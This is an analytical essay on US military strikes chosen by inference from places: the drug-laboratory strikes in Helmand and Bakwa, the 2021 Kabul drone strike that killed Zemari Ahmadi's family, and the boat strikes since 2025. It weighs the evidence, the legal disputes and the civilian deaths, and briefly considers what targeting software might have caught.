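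The fieldwork covered 21 buildings, 17 of which had been laboratories. Three of the other four were in Musa Qala: a family home, a store in the same compound, and a guest house that Taliban soldiers used. The fourth was a shop and fuel station in Bakwa. The videos raised doubts about three more targets. One was a cluster of barrels in open desert, probably a fuel depot, because the barrels were packed too closely together for anyone to heat them. The other two stood beside well-tended, irrigated fields and may have been farms. In total, seven of the 43 targets were doubtful.

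These figures do not give the campaign's error rate. Mansfield says only that the other 36 could have been laboratories, and in many of the videos the camera was too far away for him to tell. The military also chose which strikes to publish, and presumably left out those it found embarrassing. The fieldwork concentrated on places where several strikes had landed close together, and even a crude method might have done well there. In Gandam Raiz, for example, operators had crowded into one neighbourhood because they believed its well water made better heroin. It is impossible to say how much skill the 17 correct identifications required without knowing how many of the surrounding compounds were laboratories.

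The strike on the guest house may also have been intentional. CENTCOM, the American military command for the region, reported that the first night's strikes in northern Helmand hit seven drug laboratories and one command-and-control node, which could have been the guest house.

Most of the laboratories were idle when the Americans bombed them. None of the 23 videos clearly shows one in operation. The only good evidence of an active laboratory is a still thermal image of two neighbouring compounds in Gandam Raiz, with 120 barrels in one and about 75 in the other. The Americans had already bombed both on the first night, when no barrels were visible. The operators rebuilt and resumed work, and in April 2018 the Americans bombed the compounds again. Only one interviewee reported losing any drugs, nine kilograms of opium worth about $800. Drug processors have a motive to understate their stock,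 but children who searched the ruins in Musa Qala the next morning also found only traces of opium.

Mansfield thinks the military may have struck idle buildings on purpose, to avoid killing people. Residents also described warnings before the later strikes, such as flares, a low pass by an aircraft or gunfire nearby, sometimes half an hour ahead. If the military did wait until the workers had gone, it attacked when there were no drugs to destroy and when the barrels and fires that would have confirmed the buildings' purpose were out of sight.

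### The house with no sign of a family

The family home in Musa Qala belonged to Hajji Habibullah, whom local people described as an opium trader. Three bombs landed in his compound, and two of them hit the residence. According to Mansfield, they killed eight people: Habibullah, his wife, four of their children, an adult daughter who was visiting, and her one-year-old. The 2018 study lists five of the couple's children rather than four, which would bring the total to nine. The *Afghanistan Protection of Civilians in Armed Conflict Special Report* (2019) by UNAMA, the United Nations mission in the country, gives ten verified deaths: one man, three women and six children.

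The US Department of Defense rejected the allegation, saying that the coalition had watched the house for a long time without seeing any evidence that a family lived there. This is an argument from pattern of life, and its strength depends on how likely the observers were to notice a family that did live there. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of the compounds near the market house a family, and that analysts notice 70% of the families they watch. Out of 100 compounds, they will report a family at 35 and no sign of one at 65. But 15 of those 65 will house a family, so there is still a 23% chance that a family lives in a compound where analysts saw no sign of one. Even a perfect record of the previous month would not include a visiting daughter and her baby.

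The testimony of neighbours and the separate UN inquiry are much better evidence that the house was a home than the military's own video. The video shows a tethered animal, probably a dog, panicking after the first bomb, and laboratory workers told Mansfield that nobody would keep an animal among the fumes. But in another video two animals, also probably dogs, run from a building in Gandam Raiz just before a bomb hits it, and Mansfield does not count that building among the doubtful ones. If Habibullah did trade opium, analysts may have been right about him but wrong to extend their suspicion to the building where he slept.

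UNAMA gave its findings to the coalition in writing and discussed them with the coalition's civilian casualty team in December 2017. In June 2018, General Bunch told reporters that there had been no credible allegations of civilian casualties from 154 strikes.

### What a barrel is worth

The US command estimated how much money traffickers lost in a strike by counting barrels, which cost between $16 and $28 each when new. It assumed that each barrel would have brought the traffickers about $205,000 in future revenue, and that the Taliban would have received 20% of this.

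Dividing one price by the other would be unfair, because the lower one is what an operator pays to replace the barrel and the higher one, $205,000, is what traffickers might earn if they kept using it. But $205,000 is very high even as an estimate of earnings. A barrel held at most 31.5 kilograms of opium, enough for about 3.5 kilograms of morphine base (the stage before heroin). At the prices Mansfield collected for processed opiates, one barrelful would have sold for between $3,000 and $9,700, so traffickers would have needed to fill the barrel between 21 and 67 times to take in $205,000. To deny them all that money, a bomb would have had to stop the operator from working for that whole period, and drug enforcement units had found that people could replace a laboratory in three or four days.

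Mansfield compared the two methods for the larger of the active laboratories in Gandam Raiz, assuming that every barrel was full and setting a generous upper limit on the traffickers' losses.

| Laboratory with 120 barrels, in operation | US command's method | Mansfield's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Loss to the traffickers | $24.6 million | $615,000 at most |
| Loss to the Taliban | $4.9 million | $2,100, plus occasional "gifts" |

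Most strikes did far less damage than this. Destroying a typical idle compound in Gandam Raiz, with 150 barrels, caused about $13,600 in losses. Nearly a third of that was the building, which usually belonged to a landlord, not the operator. The military's method would have valued the same barrels at more than $30 million.

The Taliban's loss is so small in the second column because they took much less than 20%. Operators reported paying a tax of around 1% of the product's value, and never more than 3%. They may have understated this, but even if they paid five times as much, the Taliban lost about $10,000, not $4.9 million. The 20% figure also included a tax on the poppy harvest, which the Taliban collected from farmers before any opium reached a laboratory.

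The military's first claims should have raised suspicion. In December 2017, VOA reported that the coalition had destroyed 25 laboratories and eliminated $80 million in drug money within three weeks. Mansfield calculated that $80 million was the value of 73 tonnes of heroin, or nearly three tonnes per laboratory. To make that much, the 25 laboratories would have had to process between 8% and 11% of the largest opium crop ever recorded in Afghanistan.

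### Right about the building

Someone can visit a compound to check whether analysts were right to call it a drug laboratory. But even if every building on the target list is a laboratory, destroying them may not weaken the Taliban. The effect depends on what is inside at the time of the strike, how quickly the operator can start again, how much of the drug money reaches the Taliban, and whether they can replace it from other sources. Better cameras would help with the first of these, but the others depend on the market, and nobody can assess them by watching a compound from above.

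American commanders estimated that the Taliban operated up to 500 drug laboratories in Afghanistan. By that estimate, destroying 200 would be a heavy loss, 40% of the total. But in late 2018 local people claimed that Bakwa district alone had as many as 4,700, including idle ones. They may have exaggerated, but if the figure was even roughly right, 200 would equal only about 4% of the laboratories in that one district.

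The strikes caused some disruption. In January 2019, all 29 of the compounds the researchers had located from the videos were still out of use. Some operators had moved to other districts, and one had gone back to trading opium. In May 2018 a Taliban commander reportedly ordered laboratories out of towns because of the bombing. The military said the campaign had caused confusion and concern among the insurgents. But none of this shows a loss of income, and the market barely reacted to the first strikes. The opium bazaar in Musa Qala opened the next morning, a few steps from the ruins. When the researchers arrived, the prices of opium and heroin and the wages of laboratory workers had not changed. The price of acetic anhydride, the most expensive chemical in heroin production, had fallen by up to 40%, which if anything made heroin more profitable.

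Mansfield also estimates that a strike typically cost ten times the value of the damage it did. The first night's attack on nine buildings in Musa Qala cost at least $1.2 million and destroyed property worth $120,000 at most. This is probably the weakest of his criticisms, because armies often have good reason to use expensive bombs on cheap things. Destroying a wooden bridge may be worth a million dollars if the enemy has no other way across the river. But the drug trade in Helmand had plenty of alternatives to the buildings that were bombed.

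The military had no good way to discover any of this from the air. The Special Inspector General for Afghanistan Reconstruction (SIGAR), the US watchdog for spending there, pointed out that nobody visited the site after a strike to check what it had destroyed. Hennigan reported that the US command carried out only two such strikes in the last three months of 2018 and then ended the campaign. SIGAR's *Counter Threat Finance* (2021) concluded that US agencies still did not know the full cost and impact of their efforts against drug financing.

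### Bakwa, 5 May 2019

Several months after Iron Tempest ended, American aircraft attacked more than 60 sites in Bakwa and the neighbouring district of Delaram, in Nimroz province. The US command said the sites were methamphetamine laboratories. The strikes came between about 11 am and 1 pm, when people were inside, whereas earlier strikes had often come at night and had mainly hit empty buildings.

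UNAMA investigated for four months. Its staff interviewed more than 50 people, including victims, their relatives, Afghan officials and members of the security forces, and visited Bakwa in late June with Afghanistan's human rights commission. They required three independent types of source to verify a casualty. By mid-September they had verified 39 civilian casualties: 30 people killed, five injured, and four who were either killed or injured, though UNAMA did not know which. They also had credible reports of 37 more casualties, including 30 deaths, and reports of another 69 that they could not corroborate.

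Local people said some of the places hit had been drug laboratories. But the investigators also found strikes on homes, shops, a fuel station and vehicles. Witnesses said neighbours had gathered to see the damage at one house when a second bomb landed in the same spot.

In this attack the US command treated the buildings both as targets and as evidence about the people inside. It told UNAMA that the Taliban exclusively controlled and operated the laboratories and that everyone in them was a Taliban combatant. If so, being in a laboratory was enough to make a man a target, whatever he did there. UNAMA could not corroborate the command's account. Its sources, including some Afghan intelligence officials, said that criminal groups owned the laboratories and that the Taliban taxed them as they taxed other businesses. Many of the workers had come from other provinces because they could find no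 other job.

The casualty figures involve two disagreements, one about who counts as a civilian and one about what happened. Of the 39 verified casualties, 17 were men who had been working in a laboratory in Delaram. The US command could accept that it had killed them and still report no civilian deaths, because it classed them as combatants. The disagreement over the other 22 is factual. They included most or all of the 14 children whom UNAMA verified as killed or injured, and a young child at home is not a combatant under any theory of membership. The US command said that no women or children had been in or near the buildings.

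The investigators arrived seven weeks after the strikes, in an area under Taliban control. The Taliban, the Afghan government and NATO all helped with the visit. The investigators had witnesses whom the Americans lacked, but they did not have the American footage of the strikes. In September the US command seemed to soften its position, writing that civilian casualties were "conceivable" even after "extensive pre-strike pattern of life assessments". But RFE/RL's *U.S. Air Strikes On Alleged Afghan Drug Labs Causes 39 Civilian Casualties* reports that when the UN published its findings in October, the command again denied harming any non-combatants, citing imagery collected during the strikes and its own assessments afterwards.

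### Can money make a building a military objective?

The UN would have called the attack in Bakwa unlawful even if every site had been a laboratory. A military objective must contribute effectively to military action, and the UN considers an object that only earns money for an armed group too far removed from the fighting to do so. The United States interprets this test more broadly, extending it in the Pentagon's law of war manual to "war-supporting" and "war-sustaining" objects as well as those used in combat.

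The American view is easy to understand, because a group that cannot pay its fighters or buy ammunition will fight less. It may seem artificial to allow an attack on an ammunition truck but not on the business that paid for the load. The UN objects that this reasoning is very hard to limit. The Taliban taxed all sorts of businesses, and a bakery that pays tax to an armed group also helps sustain its war. American allies had raised similar doubts when NATO began to act against drug facilities in 2008, and some said their own laws forbade their soldiers to take part. The question has come up again with the US strikes on boats along smuggling routes since September 2025.

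The UN and the US command also disagree about which people can be targeted. The UN follows guidance from the International Committee of the Red Cross, which treats someone as a member of an armed group for targeting purposes only if his continuing role is to fight. Cooks, chemists and financiers remain civilians unless they take a direct part in hostilities. The US command told UNAMA that it did not need to show that the people in the laboratories had a combat role. In its view, someone who followed the orders of the group's leaders, or did support work like that of an army's own staff, could count as a member and therefore as a target.

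Even under the American reading, a strike must still meet the other half of the test, which is that destroying the object offers a definite military advantage. If a laboratory's contribution to the war is financial, so is the advantage of destroying it, and the legal judgment depends on an estimate of how much money the Taliban would lose. There is no public evidence that planners used the figure of $205,000 a barrel when they weighed possible civilian deaths against the expected gain. But a commander who believes that a strike will cost the Taliban $4.9 million may accept a risk to nearby civilians that he would refuse if he expected the loss to be $2,100.

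## The Kabul drone strike of 29 August 2021

On 26 August 2021, near the end of the American evacuation from Afghanistan, a suicide bomber at Kabul airport killed 13 American service members and at least 170 Afghan civilians. Three days later, an American drone fired a missile at a white Toyota Corolla in a courtyard three kilometres from the airport, because the officers in charge believed the car was about to be used in another attack. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for Nutrition and Education International, an American aid organisation. The missile killed him and nine members of his family.

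The Defense Department's *Investigation into 29 Aug CIVCAS in Afghanistan* (2021), a one-page summary of a classified review by the Air Force Inspector General, counts three men and seven children among the dead. A list of names and ages from the Center for Civilians in Conflict (CIVIC) gives the same count. The men were Ahmadi, his 20-year-old son and a 30-year-old cousin, and the children were aged two to 16.

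The Americans first became suspicious of a building, which they never bombed. They used it only as evidence about a car that had stopped there for less than 15 minutes. As far as the public accounts show, people rather than software put the evidence together. They worked in a strike cell, a small team in Qatar that received the drone video and intelligence reports and whose commander had the authority to order the attack.

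### One car, eight hours

General Kenneth McKenzie, the head of CENTCOM, described the events in a briefing on 17 September (U.S. Central Command, 2021). In the 36 hours before the strike, his forces had received more than 60 reports of imminent threats, most of them from intercepted signals. Some of the reports supported one another and some conflicted. A recurring warning was that ISIS-K, the Afghan branch of the Islamic State, would use a white Toyota Corolla in its next attack. Other intelligence indicated that the group's planners were using a particular compound. U.S. forces watched it with up to six Reaper drones on the morning of 29 August, and a white Corolla arrived there at 8:52.

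| Time | What the cameras showed | How the strike cell read it | What later evidence suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8:52 | The Corolla stops at the suspect compound and a man there hands over a bag | Contact with ISIS-K; the airport bomber had used a computer bag | The bag was a computer bag, and the car posed no threat |
| 9:35–11:22 | Three men enter a second compound, then unload bags and jugs from the car | Seemed to fit a report, received at about this time, that an ISIS-K leader was dropping off supplies | The compound contained the office of Ahmadi's employer |
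| 14:00–15:47 | Back at the second compound, men load the car | Explosives | Water containers |
| 16:51 | The car backs into a courtyard, the closest it has come to the airport | It could reach the airport in moments | Ahmadi was home |
| 16:53 | The missile hits and a large fireball follows | The car had held explosives | Most likely a propane tank behind the car |

The readings in the third column come from McKenzie and from Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force Inspector General, whose remarks Air & Space Forces Magazine reported. Truthout identifies the cargo as water in its summary of *New York Times* reporting on 66 redacted pages of CENTCOM's investigation.

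### From a house to a car

McKenzie denied that the drones had switched from one Corolla to another by mistake. "We selected this car based on its movement at a targeted area of interest," he said, adding that they had then followed it all day. So the case against Ahmadi began with someone else's suspected use of a building. The report about the building and the warning about a Corolla might have concerned different people or different days, but when a white Corolla stopped at the compound, the strike cell took both to be about the same plot.

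General Said thought the intelligence had probably been sound, but that it was a mistake to infer that it referred to "that house and that car". McKenzie defended the inference about the house. He told reporters that militants had fired rockets from the compound less than a day after the strike, although he later said they had fired from "near" it. Ahmadi stopped at the compound and was innocent, even if ISIS-K was using it. If ISIS-K was not using it, the strike cell had no good reason to look at him at all. Corollas are also very common in Kabul, so the match with the warning was weak evidence against any particular driver.

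Confirmation bias is the tendency to interpret new information as support for what one already believes. Its effect can be large even if each misreading is small. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a white Corolla seen at the compound has a 5% chance of being part of the plot (odds of 1 to 19). Analysts then see the driver do five things, such as picking up a man with a bag or loading containers. If an attacker is 1.2 times as likely as an aid worker to do each of them, the five actions multiply the odds by about 2.5 (1.2⁵), and the probability rises to 12%. But if analysts who already suspect the driver judge an attacker to be three times as likely to do each one, they multiply the odds by 243 (3⁵) and arrive at 93%. Even 12% is too high, because the calculation treats the five actions as independent evidence, and anybody who moves supplies for a living will do most of them in a day.

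Intelligence reports were arriving so often that matches were easy to find. Sixty reports in 36 hours is one every 36 minutes, so at that rate about 13 would have arrived while the drones were following the car. Any of them might have happened to fit something Ahmadi was doing. For example, the report about a leader dropping off supplies arrived at about the time the men were unloading jugs, but nothing McKenzie described tied it to their car.

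The strike cell also had little to compare Ahmadi's behaviour with. It tracked other people that day, but none as closely, because it had too few drones and, as McKenzie put it, "we thought this was a good lead". It therefore could not tell how many other drivers in Kabul had collected bags and loaded containers. Some of what it saw should have counted in Ahmadi's favour. Late in the afternoon he dropped off his passengers one by one, the first at the place where he had picked up a man that morning, as someone giving people a lift to and from work would do. McKenzie listed these stops but did not suggest that they had made anyone doubt the assessment.

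McKenzie insisted that the strike had not been rushed, but also that his forces had lacked the time to develop a pattern of life. Both statements can be true, because in eight hours his forces could watch one working day but could not learn that it was an ordinary one.

### What the reviews found

The strike cell believed there were two men in the courtyard and no civilians. When General Said later reviewed the video, he could see evidence of a child in the footage from two minutes before the launch, but The Washington Times (2021) reports that he thought the analysts could easily have missed it. He told Coffee or Die (*‘Evidence of a Child’ Visible 2 Minutes Before Kabul Drone Strike*) and other outlets that he had studied the footage for weeks, while the analysts had hours. He also already knew that there were children to look for.

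He interviewed 29 people, 22 of them directly involved, and found no violation of the law of war. In his summary, he blamed "execution errors combined with confirmation bias and communication breakdowns". The teams operating the drones, for example, could give the strike cell context only by typing it into a secure chat. Roll Call's *Pentagon investigator finds no crime in Kabul drone strike* (2021) quotes him as calling this an "aggregate process breakdown". The Pentagon's spokesman later said he did not expect anyone to be held personally accountable.

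Officials continued to misread the evidence after the missile hit. They cited the fireball as a sign that the car had contained explosives, though a gas tank could also have produced it. According to the *Times* report that Common Dreams quotes, military analysts saw within minutes that the strike might have killed civilians. CENTCOM acknowledged the possibility that evening, but on 1 September General Mark Milley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, still called the strike "righteous". Reporters from the *Times* and *The Washington Post* then reconstructed Ahmadi's day. Their findings, as summarised in Michigan Public's *Reports* (2021), cast doubt on the claim that he had been carrying explosives. A week later McKenzie admitted the mistake and said that his investigators had used some of the *Times*'s work.

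General Said warned against drawing wider conclusions from what he called a "very unique" strike, made in self-defence and under time pressure. Just Security's *Reexamining the Fundamentals of the Drone Program After the Kabul Strike* countered that his account raised questions about the basic method. Said had a point about the time pressure, since a few more days of watching would probably have shown Ahmadi driving to the same office. But more time alone does not correct confirmation bias. By the Pentagon's account, the coalition had also watched the Habibullah house in Musa Qala for a long time, and it missed the family.

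### A team to argue the other side

General Said recommended procedures to reduce confirmation bias, better sharing of information during a strike, and a review of how forces check for civilians. In August 2022 the Pentagon published a broader action plan on civilian harm, with 133 actions. One of its remedies for misidentified targets was to use red teams, which independently challenge a plan or assessment, including from an adversary's point of view.

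A red team in Qatar could have asked who used the second compound, where the Corolla spent more than three and a half hours. McKenzie's remark that "we now know" the compound included the aid organisation's office implies that the strike cell did not know this at the time. To be useful, the red team would have needed the video, the original reports and a commander who had to answer its questions before firing. If the car had held a bomb, people at the airport might have died because of a half-hour delay for argument.

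The Department of Defense Inspector General (2026), a separate office from General Said's, reviewed how the plan had been carried out. The Army had reopened a red-team school and held its first course in the autumn of 2023. The Joint Special Operations Command had made training on cognitive bias part of its mission rehearsals. The Joint Staff had added standard terms for degrees of confidence throughout its doctrine, but had not set the level of confidence an officer needs for positive identification. It replied that the plan had never required it to do so. There was therefore still no common standard for the "reasonable certainty" that McKenzie claimed for the Kabul strike.

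The Pentagon then dismantled most of the programme. Allam's *The US built a blueprint to avoid civilian war casualties* reports that about 200 people worked on it at its height, some 30 of them at a new Civilian Protection Center of Excellence. Early in 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth asked commanders to choose between cutting 65% of the staff, keeping only a small office in Washington, and abolishing the programme. ProPublica's *Top Commanders Told Hegseth Not to Cut Civilian Protection Program, Poll Showed* reports that nine commands chose the 65% cut and two rejected all three options. CENTCOM warned in a memo that cuts would bring "an increased risk of target misidentification", but they went ahead. The Intercept (2026) reports that the centre's staff fell from 40 to nine during 2025, and that the Army stopped paying for its red-team instructors.

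The Pentagon had not fully achieved any of the plan's 11 objectives by the final deadline, the end of September 2025. The cuts were only partly responsible. The Inspector General also blamed slow hiring and weak oversight, and users who tested a new database of civilian-harm incidents had found it unusable before the Army stopped funding it. He concluded that the department might no longer be complying with its own civilian-harm policy, which federal law requires it to have and follow. Elbridge Colby, the under secretary for policy, rejected the recommendation to draw up a plan for compliance and pointed out that the centre still had full-time staff.

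As of April 2026 Hegseth had announced no formal decision on the programme's future. ProPublica reported that summer, after American strikes had killed hundreds of civilians in Iran and Yemen, that the Pentagon might partly revive it. The United States has also withdrawn from work with its allies on civilian harm. ProPublica's *Empty Seat* reports that the United States was sending no delegation to a Brussels meeting of an international group on the issue that it had co-founded in 2023.

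### What software might have caught

The Intercept reports that the Pentagon is developing an AI assistant to speed up assessments of civilian harm. The New Republic's *Hegseth Swapped Key Pentagon Office for AI Before Iran War* quotes a defence official who called Palantir's Maven Smart System a "better layer of protection" for civilians. Nobody appears to have published a test of such software on the evidence from Kabul, so what follows is inference.

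The error software could most easily have caught was the failure to recognise the aid organisation's office. A program that compared each of the Corolla's stops with a register of aid organisations' premises could have flagged the second compound at 9:35, more than seven hours before the strike. This would have worked only if someone had entered the address in the register, and a person with the same register could also have made the comparison.

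Software might also have helped detect the child. A detector that marked every human figure in the video would have applied the same threshold all day, whatever the analysts had come to believe about the driver. The strike cell had reported two people, so a count of three would have been a reason to wait. But the figures in the courtyard were partly hidden, and a detector sensitive enough to detect them would probably have raised many false alarms. Someone would also have had to see the alert and stop the launch within two minutes.

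The jugs of water would have been harder to identify, because an overhead camera cannot show what is inside a closed container. A model trained on videos of bomb-makers loading cars might well have labelled the water as explosives.

Software would probably also have inferred that the car was suspect from the house it visited. If an analyst had already marked the first compound as an ISIS-K location, a program that scores vehicles by the places they visit would have raised the Corolla's score as soon as it stopped there. If the program also scored places by their visitors, the aid organisation's office would have become suspect next, and then every other car that parked outside it. The strike cell had only enough drones to make this mistake about one car, but a program with enough video could make it about hundreds.

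A program could at least weigh a loaded jug the same at four in the afternoon as at nine in the morning. But its developers would have to decide whether that weight should be 1.2 or 3, presumably by studying earlier cases. American officials counted this strike as a success for 19 days, and a model trained on their records during that time would have treated Ahmadi's day at work as an example of an attacker's behavior.

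## US strikes on boats along smuggling routes since September 2025

On 2 September 2025 an American aircraft destroyed a speedboat between Venezuela and Trinidad, killing all 11 people aboard. In the campaign that followed, which the Pentagon later named Operation Southern Spear, US forces blow up small boats that they believe are smuggling drugs through the Caribbean and the eastern Pacific. The target is always a boat or the people in it. The place is only evidence, as the compound in Kabul was, though here it is a whole smuggling route rather than a single house.

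Isacson and Walsh's *Killing Spree* (2026) counted 63 attacks on 67 boats by mid-July 2026, with 221 people dead. Isacson and Walsh work for the Washington Office on Latin America, an advocacy group, and regard the strikes as murder, but they took these figures from US government announcements. Head Topics' *U.S. military strike on alleged drug boat in Caribbean kills six* cites an Associated Press tally of more than 70 strikes by late October. CBS News' *U.S. military blows up alleged drug-smuggling boat in Caribbean Sea* reports that a strike on 30 November brought the death toll to at least 246. Counts of strikes vary a little, probably because some people count boats and others count attacks.

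The announcements usually name the person who gave the order. General Francis Donovan, the head of US Southern Command, ordered 30 of the 63 attacks, President Trump ordered 19 and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered 14. Much less is public about how their staff find and check the boats, and the operation's mission statement is classified.

The wording of the announcements hardly changes. On 16 February 2026 US forces struck three boats and killed 11 men. U.S. Southern Command said in a four-sentence press release, *Lethal Kinetic Strikes, Feb. 16, 2026* (2026), that terrorist organisations operated the boats. It also said intelligence had confirmed that the boats were "transiting along known narco-trafficking routes" and "engaged in narco-trafficking operations".

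### What a route proves

The claim about the route is easy to check with radar and a map, but it is equally true of every other boat on the same water, including those of fishermen and of people crossing between Venezuela and Trinidad for jobs or to go home. The important claim is the one about trafficking, and the command has published no evidence for it in any of these cases beyond videos of the boats.

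Suppose, with invented numbers, that one in 50 small boats in an area carries drugs. Nine in ten drug boats keep to known trafficking routes, as do three in ten of the others. By Bayes' rule, finding a boat on such a route triples the odds that it carries drugs, from 1:49 to 3:49, but the probability is still only about 6%.

US Coast Guard boardings show how often suspicion is right once investigators have added everything else they know. The Intercept's *Top Pentagon Official Admits Boat Strike May Have Killed Victims* (2026) reports that the Coast Guard stopped 212 US-bound boats it suspected of carrying drugs between 1 September 2024 and 7 October 2025, and found no contraband on 41 of them (about 19%).

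| What is known about the boat | Odds that it carries contraband | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| It is a small boat in the area (invented) | 1 to 49 | 2% |
| It is on a known trafficking route (invented) | 3 to 49 | 6% |
| The Coast Guard suspected it and stopped it (actual boardings) | 171 to 41 | 81% |

The rest of the evidence has to multiply the odds by about 68 to raise the probability from 6% to 81%, whereas the route multiplied them by three. Different invented numbers would change these factors, but unless almost everyone on the route is a smuggler, the other evidence has to raise the odds more than the route does.

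The accuracy of the strikes could be higher or lower than 81%. The military may strike only the boats it is surest about, and Secretary of State Marco Rubio told senators that forces had called off strikes several times because of doubt. Some of the 41 crews may also have thrown their cargo overboard before the Coast Guard reached them. But an officer who will never see inside the boat may be less careful than one who is about to search it. If the Coast Guard's error rate applied, about 13 of the 67 boats destroyed by mid-July carried no drugs, and at the campaign's average of 3.3 deaths per boat, about 43 people died on them. The US government has published nothing that would allow a better estimate.

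The US has occasionally described more than a boat's route. The Maritime Executive's *U.S. Completes 66th Lethal Strike on a Suspected Smuggling Boat* (2026) describes a fast-moving boat with four outboard motors and packages piled towards the bow, which US forces destroyed in the eastern Pacific that June. These details are much better evidence of smuggling than the boat's position, because few fishermen need four engines. But the boat US forces destroyed on 2 September 2025 also had four engines, and it may have been carrying passengers.

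The campaign depends on the odds that a boat on a smuggling route is a smuggler's, but the strikes also change those odds. Isacson and Walsh cite *New York Times* reporting from coastal Colombia and Ecuador, where whole communities had given up fishing because their boats often look just like the smugglers'. If half the innocent boats stay in harbour, the odds that any remaining boat is a smuggler's roughly double. If the smugglers then move to another route, the odds fall again, while the fishermen who could not afford to stay at home are still at sea. Someone would have to keep searching boats to know which of these had happened.

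### Boarding and sinking

Coast Guard crews chasing a suspected drug boat first order it to stop. If it keeps going, they may fire warning shots, then have a sharpshooter disable the engines. They then board and search the boat, and arrest its crew if they find drugs. Two retired officers, Dave Petri and William Baumgartner, wrote that American forces had stopped more than 1,000 vessels this way without deliberately killing anyone.

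Boarding a boat tests the inference that led the Coast Guard to it, which is how we know the inference was wrong in 41 cases. Analysts can study those cases to learn what misled them, and they can question the crews of the other 171 boats about who hired them. A missile destroys or scatters the cargo and usually kills everyone who could say what it was. The video looks much the same if the boat was carrying migrants. The military's own record of the strikes will therefore contain very few mistakes, however many it makes. Bombing the Ho Chi Minh Trail through cloud had the same problem.

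Physical evidence has sometimes survived by chance. In November 2025 a burned boat and two bodies washed ashore in La Guajira, northern Colombia, along with packets that reportedly held traces of something that looked and smelled like marijuana. The boat may well have been used for smuggling. Colombia's forensic agency had still not identified the bodies by the end of May.

Survivors could have provided a better test. According to US government announcements, 28 people initially survived the attacks up to mid-July 2026. US forces rescued three, killed two in a follow-up strike and did not recover the other 23. They sent one survivor each to Colombia, Ecuador and Costa Rica, and none of the three has faced charges. Ecuadorian officials told *The Washington Post* that the Americans had given them no drugs, phone records or videos they could use to justify holding the man they received.

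His release does not show that he was innocent. *The New York Times* reported that the administration wanted to keep survivors out of American courts, where it might have to reveal its evidence. Isacson and Walsh quote the Democratic congressman Adam Smith, who summarized what his Pentagon briefers had told him as "you need less evidence to kill somebody than you do to hold them".

The argument for sinking boats is that boarding them has not worked. Rubio said the day after the first strike that traffickers expect to lose 2% of their cargo and treat it as a cost of business, so only blowing up their boats will stop them. He had a point about the old approach, since Southern Command's leaders had complained for years that they had too few ships and aircraft to stop the boats they knew about. Isacson and Walsh agree that politicians have long overestimated what interdiction can do. But the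 Coast Guard still boards boats in the same waters, so boarding is evidently possible in at least some cases. Southern Command told the Pentagon's Inspector General that it could not publicly describe how it decides whether to board a boat or sink it.

### Three secret criteria

Admiral Frank Bradley, who commanded the first strike, has confirmed to the Senate that the National Security Agency, which intercepts communications, is heavily involved in the campaign. He said the campaign used processes the military had perfected over 25 years of "persona targeting", meaning strikes on people. Sarah Yager, a former adviser to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told The Intercept that nobody had ever perfected persona targeting. Other experts, including some officials, criticised an overreliance on intercepted signals.

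Hegseth's secret order of 5 August 2025 set out the targeting rules. According to *The Washington Post*, it requires "reasonable certainty" that the adult males aboard a boat belong to, or are affiliated with, one of 24 groups on a secret list, but it does not require forces to identify anyone on board. The *Post* reported in December 2025 that officials judged these links by factors such as drugs on board, the boat's route and intercepted communications. In June 2026 Senator Tim Kaine said that there were three criteria, which he was not allowed to disclose, and that evidence of narcotics was not among them. Senator Rand Paul added that weapons were not a criterion either.

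Both accounts could be true. The military might treat drugs as evidence that the crew are affiliates without requiring that evidence. In that case it could, under its own rules, destroy a boat that it did not think was carrying drugs.

Much therefore depends on who counts as an affiliate. Representative Sara Jacobs said officials told her that the connection could be "as much as three hops away" from a member. If, for illustration, everyone is in touch with 20 other people, three hops from a single member could reach as many as 8,000 people (20³), or somewhat fewer where their circles overlap. That might be nearly everyone in a small port. People at another classified briefing got the impression that little more than a conversation with a member might be enough to qualify.

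Analysts also have fewer independent sources than before. Britain, the Netherlands, France and Canada have all limited the intelligence they share, or said they will not let the United States use it for lethal strikes. They did this mainly for legal reasons, but it also leaves fewer outsiders able to contradict an American assessment.

The public record does not show that software selected any of these boats. The newsletter article *Why won't the Pentagon say if it's using AI*, by theiceman, complains that the Pentagon will not say either way. It points out that a Palantir product sheet lists Southern Command among the users of the Maven Smart System, which can detect small boats in images. This makes it plausible that software helps to find boats. The published accounts of how anyone decides that the men in them are cartel affiliates mention only intercepts, briefings and officers giving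 orders.

### Eleven people in one boat

The first strike hit a boat about 40 feet long that had left San Juan de Unare, a village in the Venezuelan state of Sucre, on the night of 1 September. The American aircraft looked like a civilian plane and carried its weapons inside the fuselage. It flew low enough to alarm the crew, who turned back towards Venezuela before it attacked. Two men climbed onto a piece of the overturned hull. About 45 minutes later Bradley ordered another strike, which killed them.

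President Trump announced that US forces had "positively identified" the dead as members of Tren de Aragua, a Venezuelan gang that his administration had designated a terrorist organization. In later classified briefings, officials said that one of the 11 had belonged to a group on the secret list and the other ten were affiliates. Bradley reportedly told lawmakers that intelligence officials had verified the identities of all 11. Several officials told The Intercept that this was untrue, and two said that forces knew some of the passengers only by a nickname.

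The number of people aboard should have raised doubts, because a drug boat of this kind usually has a crew of two or three. Every extra passenger takes up space and fuel and is one more person who might talk. In a classified briefing that autumn, someone asked Rear Admiral Brian Bennett, who oversaw special operations for the Joint Staff, whether any of the dead could have been victims of human trafficking. "They could be," he replied, according to two people who were there. Special Operations Command says it knows of no allegation that any of them were. Six current and former officials told The Intercept that the boat might have had cocaine aboard but was not making the trip only to smuggle drugs.

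One of the dead was Luis Martínez, 60, described by the Associated Press as a local crime boss. People who knew him said he smuggled both drugs and people. The Venezuelan authorities had jailed him in 2020 on human trafficking charges, after a boat he was operating capsized and nearly 25 people drowned, including two of his sons. The Americans may have been right that a smuggler was on board, but if he was known for smuggling people, that was also a reason to think that some of the others were his passengers.

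### What reporters found onshore

Associated Press reporters in Sucre spoke to people who had known nine of the men killed in the early strikes. Most were on their first or second trip and were earning at least $500 for it. The nine included a fisherman, labourers, a motorcycle taxi driver, two low-level career criminals and a crime boss who hired out his services to traffickers. InSight Crime, a research group on organised crime in the region, says that the gangs in this part of Sucre are not the ones the administration has designated, and that they had driven Tren de Aragua out.

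Chad Joseph and Rishi Samaroo, two of the six men killed in a strike on 14 October 2025, came from a fishing village in Trinidad. According to their families, they had been working in Venezuela, Samaroo on a dairy farm, and had just told their wives they were coming home.

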